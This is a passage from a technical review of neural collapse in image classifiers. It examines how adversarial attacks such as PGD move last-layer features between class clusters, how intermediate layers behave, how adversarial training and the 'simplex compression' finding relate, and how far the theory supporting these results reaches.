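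If an attacker could move the feature freely, though, it would continue along this line past the new mean. After moving twice the distance between the two means, it would point 25 degrees away from the mean of class k. The loss explains why a feature moves toward some wrong class, but not why it ends up aligned with that class's mean. The alignment presumably depends on h, the map from images to features, and on how far a bounded change to the image can move the feature.

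The small angles are also weaker evidence for leaping than they appear to be, because they describe averages. Suppose the attack carried each feature only halfway to a wrong class mean, just far enough to change the label, and each predicted class drew equally on the other nine. Write v_c for the centred clean mean of class c. The features predicted as class k would have the average

½v_k + ½ · (1/9) Σ v_c = ½v_k − (1/18)v_k = (4/9)v_k,

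where the sum runs over the nine classes other than k and equals −v_k. This average points exactly along the clean mean of class k, although every feature has stopped at the boundary. Only its length, 44% of the original, would reveal what had happened.

*The Odds are Odd* gives some evidence against this alternative. Natural images lay slightly closer to the decision boundary than the adversarial images made from them, so the attacks had moved the images well past the boundary into the wrong class. The targeted attacks of Su and colleagues are a more direct test of the alternative.

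### Attacks with a fixed target

These attacks push each class i towards class i+1 in a cycle. All of them succeeded, so the usual neural collapse statistics applied again. Each target class received features from only one other class, so averaging could no longer hide features that stopped halfway.

If the features had stopped there, the ten averages would be (v_i + v_{i+1})/2. Each would have a cosine of 0.375 with two of the others and −0.25 with the other seven, whereas every cosine in a simplex is −0.111. The equal-angle statistic, which is the average gap between the cosines and −0.111, would be 0.22.

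Su and colleagues found instead that this statistic fell towards zero, as it does for clean images. The NC3 measure also vanished, so the average of each target group pointed along the weight vector of the target class. They also measured the angles between the perturbed and clean class means, with and without subtracting the global mean. So on average, the features move past the boundary in the direction of the target's class mean.

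The class means did not regain equal lengths, and NC1 did not converge because the features within each target group remained scattered. One likely reason for the unequal lengths is that lengthening a feature along the target's weight vector lowers the targeted loss further. Nothing in the attack's objective stops the feature at its original length, and ten steps may take some classes further than others. The statistic for lengths is not adjusted for scale, so it would also rise if the attack simply lengthened all the features.

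The paper's introduction states the result more strongly: perturbed points end up "almost exactly" at the target's class mean. That is accurate for the average direction but too strong for individual features. Suppose each feature is the target mean plus a random displacement at right angles to it, half as long as the mean. A typical feature would point 27 degrees away from the mean, but the average over the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class would be off by only about 0.4 degrees, because the displacements mostly cancel. The more cautious wording in the results section, a "less concentrated structure around the original simplex", fits the measurements better.

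The attack still moves the features a long way. If the class means have length r, two of them are about 1.49r apart, and the attack moves the features roughly that far while changing the image by at most 1.74. The Lipschitz constant of h must therefore be at least about 0.86r. Random noise of the same length hardly moves the features, so h is steep in some directions around the training images and nearly flat in most others.

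### A worked example with ten classes

An idealised attack shows how much the simplex's disappearance depends on the labels. Before the attack, ten classes are perfectly collapsed, and their centred means v_1 to v_10 have length r. The attack moves each image's feature exactly onto the mean of another class, with each class's images split evenly among the nine wrong classes.

If the features are grouped by their predicted labels, every statistic is still zero. This is because each group has the same size and sits at a single point, and the ten points are the corners of the original simplex.

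If we group the features by true label, the mean of class c becomes the average of the other nine corners, which is −v_c/9. The ten new means form another regular simplex, one-ninth the size and reflected through the centre. They have equal lengths and their pairwise cosines are still −1/9, so NC2 holds exactly. NC3 fails as badly as possible, because every mean now points opposite to its weight vector.

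NC1 changes the most. Let Σ_B be the between-class covariance of the clean features. Shrinking the means ninefold divides it by 81. The features as a whole still occupy the ten corners in equal numbers, so their total covariance is still Σ_B. The total is always the sum of the within-class and between-class parts, which leaves (80/81)Σ_B within the classes. The statistic is therefore

tr((Σ_B/81)† · (80/81)Σ_B) = 80 · tr(Σ_B†Σ_B) = 80 · 9 = 720,

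since Σ_B has rank nine. It jumps from 0 to 720 although the features still sit at exactly ten points. For C classes the value is C(C−1)(C−2), which comes to 970,200 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A very high NC1 under true labels is thus what perfect leaping would produce.

The example also helps explain why Su and colleagues saw the equal angles disappear under true labels. The angles stay equal when features leap to other classes, as long as each class spreads evenly among the wrong ones. So either the attack favoured some wrong classes, or the features landed away from the class means. The unequal group sizes suggest the first cause, and the scatter and unequal lengths suggest the second.

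Uneven leaping can greatly distort the angles. Suppose the images of class i split equally between classes i+1 and i+2 and land exactly on those means. The true-label means then have the same cosines as in the halfway case above, 0.375 and −0.25, and the equal-angle statistic is again 0.22. NC1 is 24, far below 720, because each class is scattered over two points instead of nine. Real attacks plausibly behave more like this, since it should take a smaller change to make a cat look like a dog than like a ship.

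Su and colleagues also varied the attack radius on CIFAR-10, using 2/255 and 4/255 as well as 8/255 and scaling the step size to match. The NC statistics rose steadily with the radius. A stronger attack could be gradually moving every feature further from its class mean, or it could be making more features leap to a wrong class while the rest stay put. The table shows the idealised case in which only a share of each class leaps, again evenly over the nine wrong classes.

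| Share of features that leap | Accuracy | True-label class mean | NC1 with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | v_c | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.89v_c | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.44v_c | 36.6 |
| Close to 90% | Close to 10% | Close to 0 | Grows without limit |
| 100% | 0% | −0.11v_c | 720 |

All-or-nothing leaps can therefore produce a smooth rise in NC1 as the radius grows. But NC1 peaks when nine tenths of the features have leapt, because every class is then spread equally over all ten corners and the true-label means coincide. It falls as the remaining features leap. The table would be a poor guide to NC1 values in a trained network, where the leaps are uneven and the features scatter around their destinations.

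### Comparison with the robustness gains of 2020

These results seem to contradict Papyan and colleagues' finding that changing their networks' predictions took larger perturbations as collapse proceeded, but a comparison of scales suggests that both findings can hold.

The median gain in 2020 was 0.0252, measured as the perturbation's length relative to the image's. Papyan and colleagues standardised the pixel values, which for CIFAR-10 involves dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.25. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes about 0.13 on this scale, where a typical pixel value has a magnitude of about one. An attack that changes every pixel by the full 8/255 therefore has a relative length of roughly 0.13, about five times the median gain. If the shortest perturbation that fools a network doubled from 0.025 to 0.05, an attack at 8/255 would still be more than twice as long.

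This is rough arithmetic across different norms, networks and datasets, and several adjustments would change the ratio:

- DeepFool looks for the shortest Euclidean perturbation, whereas an l∞ attack spends part of its length on pixels that hardly matter. With the factors of 44 and 55 from the linear approximation, the effective relative length falls from 0.13 to about 0.10, or four times the median gain.
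- If Papyan and colleagues computed the ratio on the original pixel values, the attack's relative length would be about 0.06, a little more than twice the median gain.
- The median covers seven datasets, and the mean gain, which a few large values dominate, exceeds the reach of the attack altogether.

The choice of radius matters even more. The usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, 128/255, corresponds to a relative length of about 0.036 in standardised pixels, only 1.4 times the median gain, and an l∞ radius of 2/255 to about 0.03. If late training does make networks harder to attack, PGD would be most likely to detect the improvement at radii like these, with accuracy measured throughout the terminal phase. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy would be close to zero with or without the improvement.

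The attacks show that a network can collapse almost completely on its training images and still misclassify nearly all of them after a change too small to notice. Even the widest possible margin between class means did not protect these networks at the attack radii researchers normally use. These results don't refute the weaker observation that robustness rises while collapse proceeds, but they matter more to anyone hoping to use collapse as a defence.

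### Limits and later work

The evidence comes from two convolutional networks and three fairly small datasets, none with more than 100 classes. The main measurements were made on training images. Su and colleagues also tracked test images, but under standard training the features of these images did not collapse even without an attack, so there was no complete simplex for an attack to destroy.

Cluster leaping may also depend on the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which carries features deep into the wrong class. DeepFool can also fool the network on every image, but it stops almost as soon as the label changes, so it would probably leave many features near the boundary. Su and colleagues' description of where the features go may therefore not extend to other attacks. Their conclusion that the networks are fragile doesn't depend on the choice of attack, since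 any successful attack is enough to establish it.

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the full set of measurements. In the closest follow-up, *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set. They used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the same l∞ radius of 8/255 and 20 steps. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 4.9% on both networks. In the late layers, the perturbed features moved away from the centre of their true class, which Sun and colleagues describe as a gradual change from the correct class to a wrong one. This agrees with cluster leaping and extends it to images outside the training set. But they measured the cosine similarity between features and class centres, not NC1 to NC4 on the perturbed features,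 so their results can't confirm the unequal lengths or the return of the equal angles.

Other researchers have adopted the general conclusion without repeating the experiment. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a training method that adds a loss on the features, cites Su and colleagues as a reason to test robustness separately instead of inferring it from how compact the clean features are.

The evidence on transformers comes from separate studies. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on MNIST's handwritten digits. The model met a relaxed criterion for collapse, with NC1 levelling off between 0.015 and 0.021, and reached a test accuracy of 98.8%. The study tested whether transformers collapse, but not what an attack does to them afterwards.

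Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, studied images that look identical to people but have very different representations in a vision transformer, and unrelated images that have the same representation. Cluster leaping would be a special case, in which the new representation resembles that of a particular wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) is closer to the work on collapse because it predicts patterns of attack from the arrangement of features, but it uses "features" to mean the separate properties that a network represents, not the whole last-layer vector whose class averages form the simplex. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature interferes with others. The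 paper showed the effect first in small synthetic models and then in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

Repeating Su and colleagues' measurements on a transformer could also help explain why the perturbed class means have unequal lengths. In the transformer that *Neural Collapse Dynamics* used, a normalisation step just before the classifier keeps every feature vector's length near 11.3, so an attack on such a network has little room to lengthen or shorten individual features. If the perturbed class means still had unequal lengths, the cause would have to be scatter within the classes, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter mean.

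## Collapse and robustness in the layers before the last

Because an attack's changes to an image pass through every earlier layer before reaching the last one, Su and colleagues also measured collapse in the earlier layers. The perturbed features there were as well clustered as the clean ones, and a simple classifier built on them still labelled about 40% of the perturbed images correctly. Su and colleagues concluded that early layers are more robust. But they aimed every attack at the output of the whole network, so their evidence shows only that early layers are more robust to attacks of that kind.

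### Measuring collapse at an intermediate layer

Let h_l(x) be the output of layer l, flattened into a vector. The earlier definitions carry over with h_l in place of h. Each class has a mean μ_{c,l}, the average of h_l over its training images, and these means give a within-class covariance Σ_{W,l} and a between-class covariance Σ_{B,l} for the layer. NC1 at layer l is tr(Σ_{B,l}†Σ_{W,l}). The nearest-class-centre rule assigns an image to the class whose μ_{c,l} is closest to h_l(x), so any layer can be used as a classifier without further training.

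Su and colleagues applied this after the first convolutional layer and each of the four residual blocks of their ResNet18, and after each of the eight convolutional blocks of their VGG11. The first layer of a ResNet18 typically turns a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 numbers, and their covariance matrix has more than four billion entries, so Su and colleagues shrank the largest outputs by averaging neighbouring values. This averaging could hide part of an attack's effect on NC1, because changes that alternate in sign from one position to the next cancel out.

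*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) avoids the matrix inverse by using a simpler statistic, the class-distance normalised variance. For two classes, this is the average of their variances divided by the squared distance between their means. The study tracked this statistic through the layers of a ResNet18 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the corruptions were ordinary image damage, not adversarial attacks.

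### The law of data separation

On clean training images, collapse builds up gradually with depth. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, computed the NC1 trace at every layer, called it D_l, and found

D_l ≈ ρˡ D_0,

where D_0 is the value for the raw images and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer thus reduces the scatter within classes, relative to the separation between them, by about the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. If D_0 were 100, it would fall to 37 after five layers, 13 after ten and 2.2 after nineteen. Across three depths and three optimisation methods, the correlation between log D_l and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger.

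The law appears late in training, though earlier than neural collapse. At the start, D may rise with depth. He and Su found that the law did not appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs during training. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it was less clear in a ResNet18, one of the two designs that Su and colleagues attacked. The *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* treats even separation as one of several possible regimes. In that theory, the amount of noise and nonlinearity in a network determines whether all layers contribute equally to separating the classes or whether the shallow or the deep ones contribute more.

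He and Su also argue that the law improves robustness to changes in the weights. Suppose such a change adds a small ε to every layer's ratio r_l = D_l/D_{l−1}. The total reduction, which is the product of these ratios, then changes by approximately that product times ε Σ 1/r_l. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all the ratios are equal. Two layers with ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 4, while ratios of 0.25 and 1 give 5. The argument treats the images as fixed, so it doesn't apply to attacks that change them.

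### Clean and perturbed features, layer by layer

Su and colleagues found the same progressive collapse on clean images in their standardly trained networks. Features of the perturbed images had about the same NC1 as those of the clean images in the early layers, but did not collapse in the later ones. They inferred that clean and adversarial data are "indistinguishable" in the early layers.

Equal NC1 values alone can't establish this. NC1 compares the scatter and separation within one set of features, so it would not change if an attack moved every cat to the dog cluster and every dog to the cat cluster. The nearest-class-centre rule is a better test because it uses the clean class means as fixed reference points. When built on early layers, it correctly classified about 40% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images in both the training and test sets, while the whole network classified almost none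 correctly.

How robust this makes the early layers depends on how accurate the same rule is on clean images. If clean and perturbed features coincide there, the two accuracies must be almost equal, and the rule is a mediocre classifier that the attack barely affects. The law of data separation suggests that the rule would be mediocre, since the classes still overlap heavily after a few layers. If its accuracy instead fell from 80% to 40%, the rule would have lost half its accuracy to an attack that didn't target it.

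Gradual amplification could explain why the features diverge only in later layers. Suppose an attack displaces the features, and each of 18 layers increases the displacement by 30% relative to the typical length of a feature. The displacement grows by a factor of 1.7 after two layers and 112 after all 18. An attack on the final output selects directions that the whole sequence of layers amplifies, and these directions need not have much effect on the first few layers.

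NC1 fell more slowly with depth in adversarially trained networks than in standardly trained ones. The early-layer rules of the adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on perturbed images, which seems paradoxical. Su and colleagues caution that the two accuracies are not directly comparable. Each network was tested on perturbations computed against itself, so the two sets of early layers received different images.

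### Transferred and direct attacks

PGD follows the gradient of the loss at the network's output, and that loss has no term for moving an early-layer feature closer to the wrong class mean. The early-layer rule's 40% is therefore its accuracy under a transferred attack, one made against a different classifier.

The linear approximation that separates attacks from random noise suggests how large the difference could be. The rule chooses between two classes by comparing squared distances, and the gap between these distances is linear in h_l. If h_l is nearly linear in the image for small changes, a perturbation unrelated to the gap's gradient has no more effect than noise, while a direct attack on a CIFAR-10 image would change the gap about 44 times as much. Real transferred attacks are probably not entirely unrelated to that gradient, but an early-layer rule could withstand them easily and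 still fail under a much smaller direct attack.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), an earlier defence, relies on the same observation about early layers. At every layer of an ordinary trained network, it finds the 75 training images whose features are most similar to those of the test image. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label, and compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of images whose labels are known. It predicts the label that fits best, and the quality of the fit gives a score called credibility, which should be low for adversarial images.

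They tested it on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives accuracy on adversarial images made against the underlying network. The basic iterative method takes repeated sign-gradient steps, much like the PGD attack of Su and colleagues, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean norm.

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | Deep k-Nearest Neighbours |
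|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

Papernot and McDaniel attributed the recovered accuracy to the first layers, where the neighbours of an adversarial image still came from its true class. The recovery was large only against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they ran in a setting that barely crosses the decision boundary. On traffic signs, the lower-layer neighbours of adversarial images had a wider mix of labels than the neighbours of clean images. The attack therefore affected the lower layers of that network, which fits poorly with the idea that those layers represent clean and perturbed images in the same way.

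Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack that picked a guide image from another class and changed the input until its first-layer features resembled the guide's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an l∞ radius of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They noted that many of the successful adversarial images had become ambiguous to people as well.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that this attack was stricter than necessary, because an attacker only has to change the labels of enough neighbours, not reproduce one particular image's features. Counting neighbours has no useful gradient, because a training image is either among the nearest 75 or not. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard cutoff with a smooth function of distance, summed over all layers and 75 training images from the target class. Gradient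 descent could then pull the input towards many of these images at once.

On MNIST, this attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44% at a radius of 0.2, where the guide-image attack left it at 88.91%. At 0.3, this attack reduced accuracy to zero. The 2018 test used the same defence, dataset and radius, but its attack failed on four fifths of the images. Rejecting images with low credibility didn't repair the defence. A credibility threshold of 0.1 lowered the accuracy on clean images to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the adversarial images at radius 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

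This history is a reason for caution about the 40% figure, but it doesn't show that the first layer is easy to fool. Sitawarin and Wagner displayed the neighbours for one example, in which most first-layer neighbours still had the correct label and the attack succeeded through its effect on the later layers. They also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that used raw pixels, in effect layer zero, and it kept 85.14% accuracy at the l∞ radius of 0.2. Under a Euclidean attack, the successful perturbations had an average length of 6.57, compared with 2.16 for the deep version. They suspected that 0.2 was too small a radius and that the l∞ norm is poorly suited to attacking Euclidean pixel distances. Still, at least on MNIST, the raw-pixel classifier was harder to fool than the deep version, even when the attack targeted it. It is doubtful that this carries over to photographs, because raw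 pixels separate handwritten digits unusually well.

### Attacks aimed at single layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) comes closest to testing the claim on photographs. It trained a linear classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers of a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Under attacks on the final output at an l∞ radius of 8/255, the probability of the target class rose only in the very last layers, much as Su and colleagues' results would suggest.

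The study then tested attacks on classifiers at other depths. Attacks on early layers disrupted those layers but left the middle and late ones largely unaffected, and attacks on middle layers mainly affected the middle. This weakens the claim that early layers are special. If surviving an attack aimed at another layer counts as robustness, the late layers are robust too, since they survive attacks on the early ones. The study used trained linear classifiers, not nearest-class-centre rules, so the result may not transfer exactly to the networks of Su and colleagues.

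The paper used this independence between layers to build a defence that combines their predictions and takes the image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the whole combination. At 8/255, they reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had hidden useful gradients from earlier attacks. A single perturbation can therefore fool the combination, even if an attack on one layer doesn't fool the others.

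Sun and colleagues proposed a similar vote in 2025. They store the class centres of every layer after training and weight each layer's similarities to find the most robust intermediate layers. This vote needs the same kind of direct test before its accuracy can count as evidence of robustness.

There is also evidence that the vulnerability begins in the early layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different portions of VGG and ResNet networks on clean or adversarial images. Retraining only the high-level layers was not enough to make a network robust, and they traced the susceptibility to the layers that extract low-level features. They also reported that early-layer outputs for adversarial images differ statistically from those for clean ones. This is compatible with the 40% figure, because a perturbed feature can stay nearest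 to its correct class mean in an early layer while carrying a small change that later layers amplify and can't remove.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing measurement is a direct attack on the nearest-class-centre rule at each layer of a collapsed network. For an image of class y, the attacker would raise

‖h_l(x+δ) − μ_{y,l}‖² − min_{c≠y} ‖h_l(x+δ) − μ_{c,l}‖²,

which becomes positive as soon as another class mean is nearer than the correct one. PGD can do this without the smoothing that Sitawarin and Wagner needed, because distances to fixed class means already have gradients. At every layer, the experiment would compare the rule's accuracy on clean images, on images made to fool the whole network, and on images made to fool that layer's rule, at several radii and with repeated random starts.

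The raw pixels would provide an exact check. For l = 0, h_l(x) is the image itself, and the smallest l∞ change that makes class c nearer than class y is

(‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ_y‖²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_y‖₁),

ignoring the limits on pixel values. If two class means differed by the same amount at every pixel, an image lying exactly on one mean would need a change of half that difference. Any difference below 16/255 would leave even this most typical image exposed to an attack of 8/255.

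If direct attacks at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the early-layer rules to near zero, the 40% would reflect only the poor transfer of attacks between layers. If the early rules kept most of their clean accuracy at radii where the last layer fails, Su and colleagues' conclusion would stand, and the loss of robustness could be traced to the layers after the early ones. No published study appears to have run this test on networks trained to collapse. Running it on adversarially trained networks as well would allow a fair comparison between the two kinds of training, since each rule would be tested with an attack designed for it.

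## Collapse in adversarially trained networks, 2023 to 2025

Adversarial training stops the features of perturbed images from leaping between class clusters, at least on training images. Su and colleagues retrained their two architectures on perturbed images until the networks classified every training image correctly with and without an attack. The clean features collapsed to a simplex, as they do under standard training, and the perturbed features now formed a simplex aligned with it. In 2025, researchers at Wuhan University reported that adversarial training also makes the simplex smaller.

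### Two simplices in the same directions

The set-up matched the attack experiments, except that each weight update used images perturbed against the current network. Those images were also used to compute the collapse statistics for perturbed features. As the loss on the perturbed images approached zero, the statistics fell for both clean and perturbed features, and adding Gaussian noise to the clean images made no visible difference. The perturbed features stayed more scattered around their class means than the clean ones.

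Su and colleagues compared the two simplices by averaging the angle between the clean and perturbed means of each class. This angle rose early in training and then gradually fell towards zero. They attribute the rise to clusters forming as clean accuracy improves, which lets attacks succeed more often and move the perturbed means away from the clean ones. Before then, the network classifies few images correctly, attacked or not, so there are no clean clusters for an attack to pull features out of. The network learns to hold the perturbed features in place only later in training.

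Su and colleagues concluded that the two simplices are "exactly the same". Their evidence is slightly too weak for this wording, because both of their distance measures are angles, which ignore length. Suppose the clean features of a ten-class network sit at their class means, and an attack moves each feature a fraction t of the way towards another class's mean, with the targets spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The perturbed mean of class c is then (1 − 10t/9) times the clean one. For t below one half, the network still classifies every perturbed image correctly.

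| Share of the way moved (t) | Angle between clean and perturbed means | Length of perturbed mean, relative to clean | NC1 of perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 7.2 |

Every row has perfect robust accuracy and two perfectly aligned simplices, but in the last row the attack moves each feature almost to the decision boundary. Accuracy and angles therefore cannot show that the perturbed features stayed near their clean positions. The fall in NC1 is better evidence that they did, though the remaining scatter suggests that the attack still moves them somewhat. If it moves them mostly towards wrong classes, the perturbed simplex should be slightly smaller than the clean one.

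The nearest-class-centre rule withstood the attacks, as did the network. Su and colleagues designed the perturbations to change the network's output, not the rule's. This was a serious weakness in the early-layer results, but it matters less in the last layer, where NC2 and NC3 make the rule and the network agree, so both misclassify the same images. However, the networks were trained and tested with the same kind of short PGD attack, and a stronger search might have found perturbations that this one missed. These results are also all for training images, and test images behave differently.

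### Other norms, datasets and radii

The pattern also held for l2 attacks, for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNette. The l2 radius for ImageNette (1536/255) is 12 times the radius for CIFAR-10 (128/255), but the attacks differ much less in strength because ImageNette images contain 25 times as many pixel values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, it amounts to 5.5/255 per pixel value on ImageNette, about 2.4 times the 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

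Su and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at l∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, then measured them on images perturbed by 8/255. The collapse statistics improved steadily with the training radius, from the disorder seen after standard training to the simplex seen after training at 8/255, with no sign of a threshold at which the simplex suddenly became stable. Because the networks trained at smaller radii were tested on larger perturbations than they had trained on, four times as large for the 2/255 network, the experiment measures how far resistance extends beyond the training radius. It doesn't settle whether a network trained at 2/255 collapses just as tightly on images perturbed by 2/255, although the free-features argument suggests that it should.

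### Why perturbed features should collapse

The adversarial objective contains a maximum over perturbations, but once the attacker has chosen a perturbation for each image, the remaining objective is ordinary cross-entropy on slightly altered images. If the features of those images are free variables, as in the unconstrained features model, the alterations do not affect the theory, and the optimum is still a collapsed simplex. Zhu and colleagues had already found collapse on images with random labels, so a little adversarial noise in the images should not prevent it.

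A short extension of this argument also covers the attacker's choice. Suppose the feature map can assign any vector to any image, and the attacker picks the image with the highest loss, including the penalty on feature length, in the ball of radius ε around each training image. Let M be the lowest value that the regularised loss can take in the ordinary model.

1. Picking one image from each ball gives an ordinary training set, on which the loss is at least M. The attacker does at least as much damage as any such pick, so the adversarial loss is also at least M.
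2. The network can reach M by sending each entire ball to its class's corner of the optimal simplex. The attacker's choice then makes no difference.
3. No other arrangement reaches M. If the adversarial loss equals M, every pick of one image per ball must also have a loss of exactly M. For given weights and biases, each class has only one best feature vector, so every image in every ball of that class must have it.

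The argument holds only if balls from different classes do not overlap. For an l∞ radius of 8/255, any two training images from different classes must therefore differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, which photographs of different things easily do.

In this idealised model, clean and perturbed features lie on the same simplex, as Su and colleagues found. The model also explains why clean features collapse even though clean images are not used directly in the weight updates, because each clean image lies inside its own ball. Two further predictions fit the evidence less well. Perturbed features should have no more scatter than clean ones, but they have more. The simplex should also be the same size at every radius ε, because neither M nor the arrangement that reaches it depends on ε. Any change in size must come from something the model leaves out.

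### Where the argument stops being a proof

The free-features model's most important omission is the difficulty of making h flat. A real network has to keep its features almost constant over a whole ball of images in 3,072 dimensions and still change them a lot between one ball and the next. With a finite number of weights and a penalty on their size, the network may do better by letting the perturbed features move a little.

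Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee against false minima for a fixed set of images, but in adversarial training the perturbations change whenever the weights do. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so it may leave parts of each ball untested. In some free-features models, the simplex is not the optimum. *CÆNL* cites work on multi-layer versions in which lower-rank solutions, which use fewer dimensions than a simplex, have a lower loss than collapse.

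Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, removed part of the difficulty by studying a three-layer network that receives actual inputs. They proved that NC1 holds approximately wherever both the loss and its gradient are small, and that the remaining scatter depends on how small they are. This could apply to adversarial training late in a run. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the adversarial loss is the ordinary gradient on the current worst-case images. A network that adversarial training has almost stopped changing is therefore also nearly stationary for ordinary training on those images, held fixed. If the theorem's other conditions hold for these images, their features must be close to collapse. But Wu and Mondelli treat the first two layers as extremely wide, and they prove only NC1. Nobody seems to have extended the argument to the minimax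 problem or to networks like those in the experiments.

### The implicit bias of adversarial training

Other theorists have studied the problem without assuming free features. When many networks fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends to settle on particular kinds of solution, a tendency called its implicit bias. On data that a linear classifier can separate, standard training drives the weights towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point.

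Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analysed adversarial training for a linear classifier with weight vector θ and two classes. The worst-case attack of l2 radius c lowers every correct score by exactly c‖θ‖₂, whatever the image. If c is smaller than the largest achievable margin γ, the weights grow without limit and their direction converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as in standard training. With c chosen close to γ, adversarial training reaches a directional error of e in roughly 1/e² steps, while the bound for standard training grows like exp(1/e). For an error of 0.1, that is 100 steps against 22,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, independently found a similar gap between polynomial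 and exponential time.

For l2 attacks on a linear classifier, adversarial training converges to the same classifier as standard training. This is a poor model of deep networks, where the two methods give very different robustness at the same l2 radius. The l∞ case is more instructive because the limits differ. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training under these attacks converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin after a worst-case perturbation of every training point.

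In a simple example, the two classes are one training image x and its negative −x, where the first coordinate of x is 1 and the other 100 are 0.2. Standard training gives weights proportional to x. With weights equal to x, the score is 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5, and an l∞ attack of radius 0.3 can lower it by 0.3 × (1 + 100 × 0.2) = 6.3, which is enough to flip the label. Adversarial training gives weights proportional to x after subtracting 0.3 from every coordinate and setting negative results to zero. Only the first coordinate keeps a nonzero weight. With that weight scaled to 1, the score is 1 and the attack lowers it by 0.3. Both classifiers map the two clean images to opposite points, which form the two-class simplex, so the clean simplex doesn't show that they use different parts of the image.

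Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended these results to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the outputs by a power of that constant. For deep linear networks on separable data, they again found convergence to the maximum-margin direction of the original data. For nonlinear homogeneous networks trained against several gradient attacks, including PGD, they showed that the limiting direction of the parameters satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin on the adversarial examples. Training therefore keeps favouring separation of the perturbed images after it has classified them all correctly, and this same pressure produces a simplex when the features can be optimised freely.

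It still falls well short of explaining the collapse that Su and colleagues observed. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that every optimum of the margin problem satisfies the KKT conditions, but points that are not optimal may satisfy them too. It also gives ResNets as an example of non-homogeneous networks, whose implicit bias was not well understood at the time. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since proved margin and KKT results for some such networks, but a result for gradient descent on fixed data does not automatically cover an attacker who responds to the weights. A large margin in parameter space is also not the same as NC1 or NC2, since many arrangements of features separate the classes without forming a simplex.

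Li and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear case, training networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 9 in MNIST. Adversarial training lowered the loss on clean training images faster than standard training did, but the advantage shrank as they widened the hidden layer. They attributed this to larger margins in the wider networks, which would require a larger attack radius.

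### Simplex compression

*Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks* (Cao, Chen and Liu, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2025) reports in its abstract that the geometric size of the simplex falls under adversarial training, and falls further as the perturbation radius grows. Measuring angles alone would not detect this change, which the paper calls simplex compression. The abstract mentions evidence from "a wide range of models and datasets" and a theoretical framework that explains the observations, but it gives no measured sizes and no assumptions for the theory. It also doesn't define geometric size, though the natural reading is the length of the centred class means.

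This is compatible with the results from 2023. Su and colleagues measured angles, which don't depend on size, and their statistic for equal lengths measures how much the lengths vary between classes, not the lengths themselves. So a network's simplex could shrink by half and the network would still pass all of their tests for collapse.

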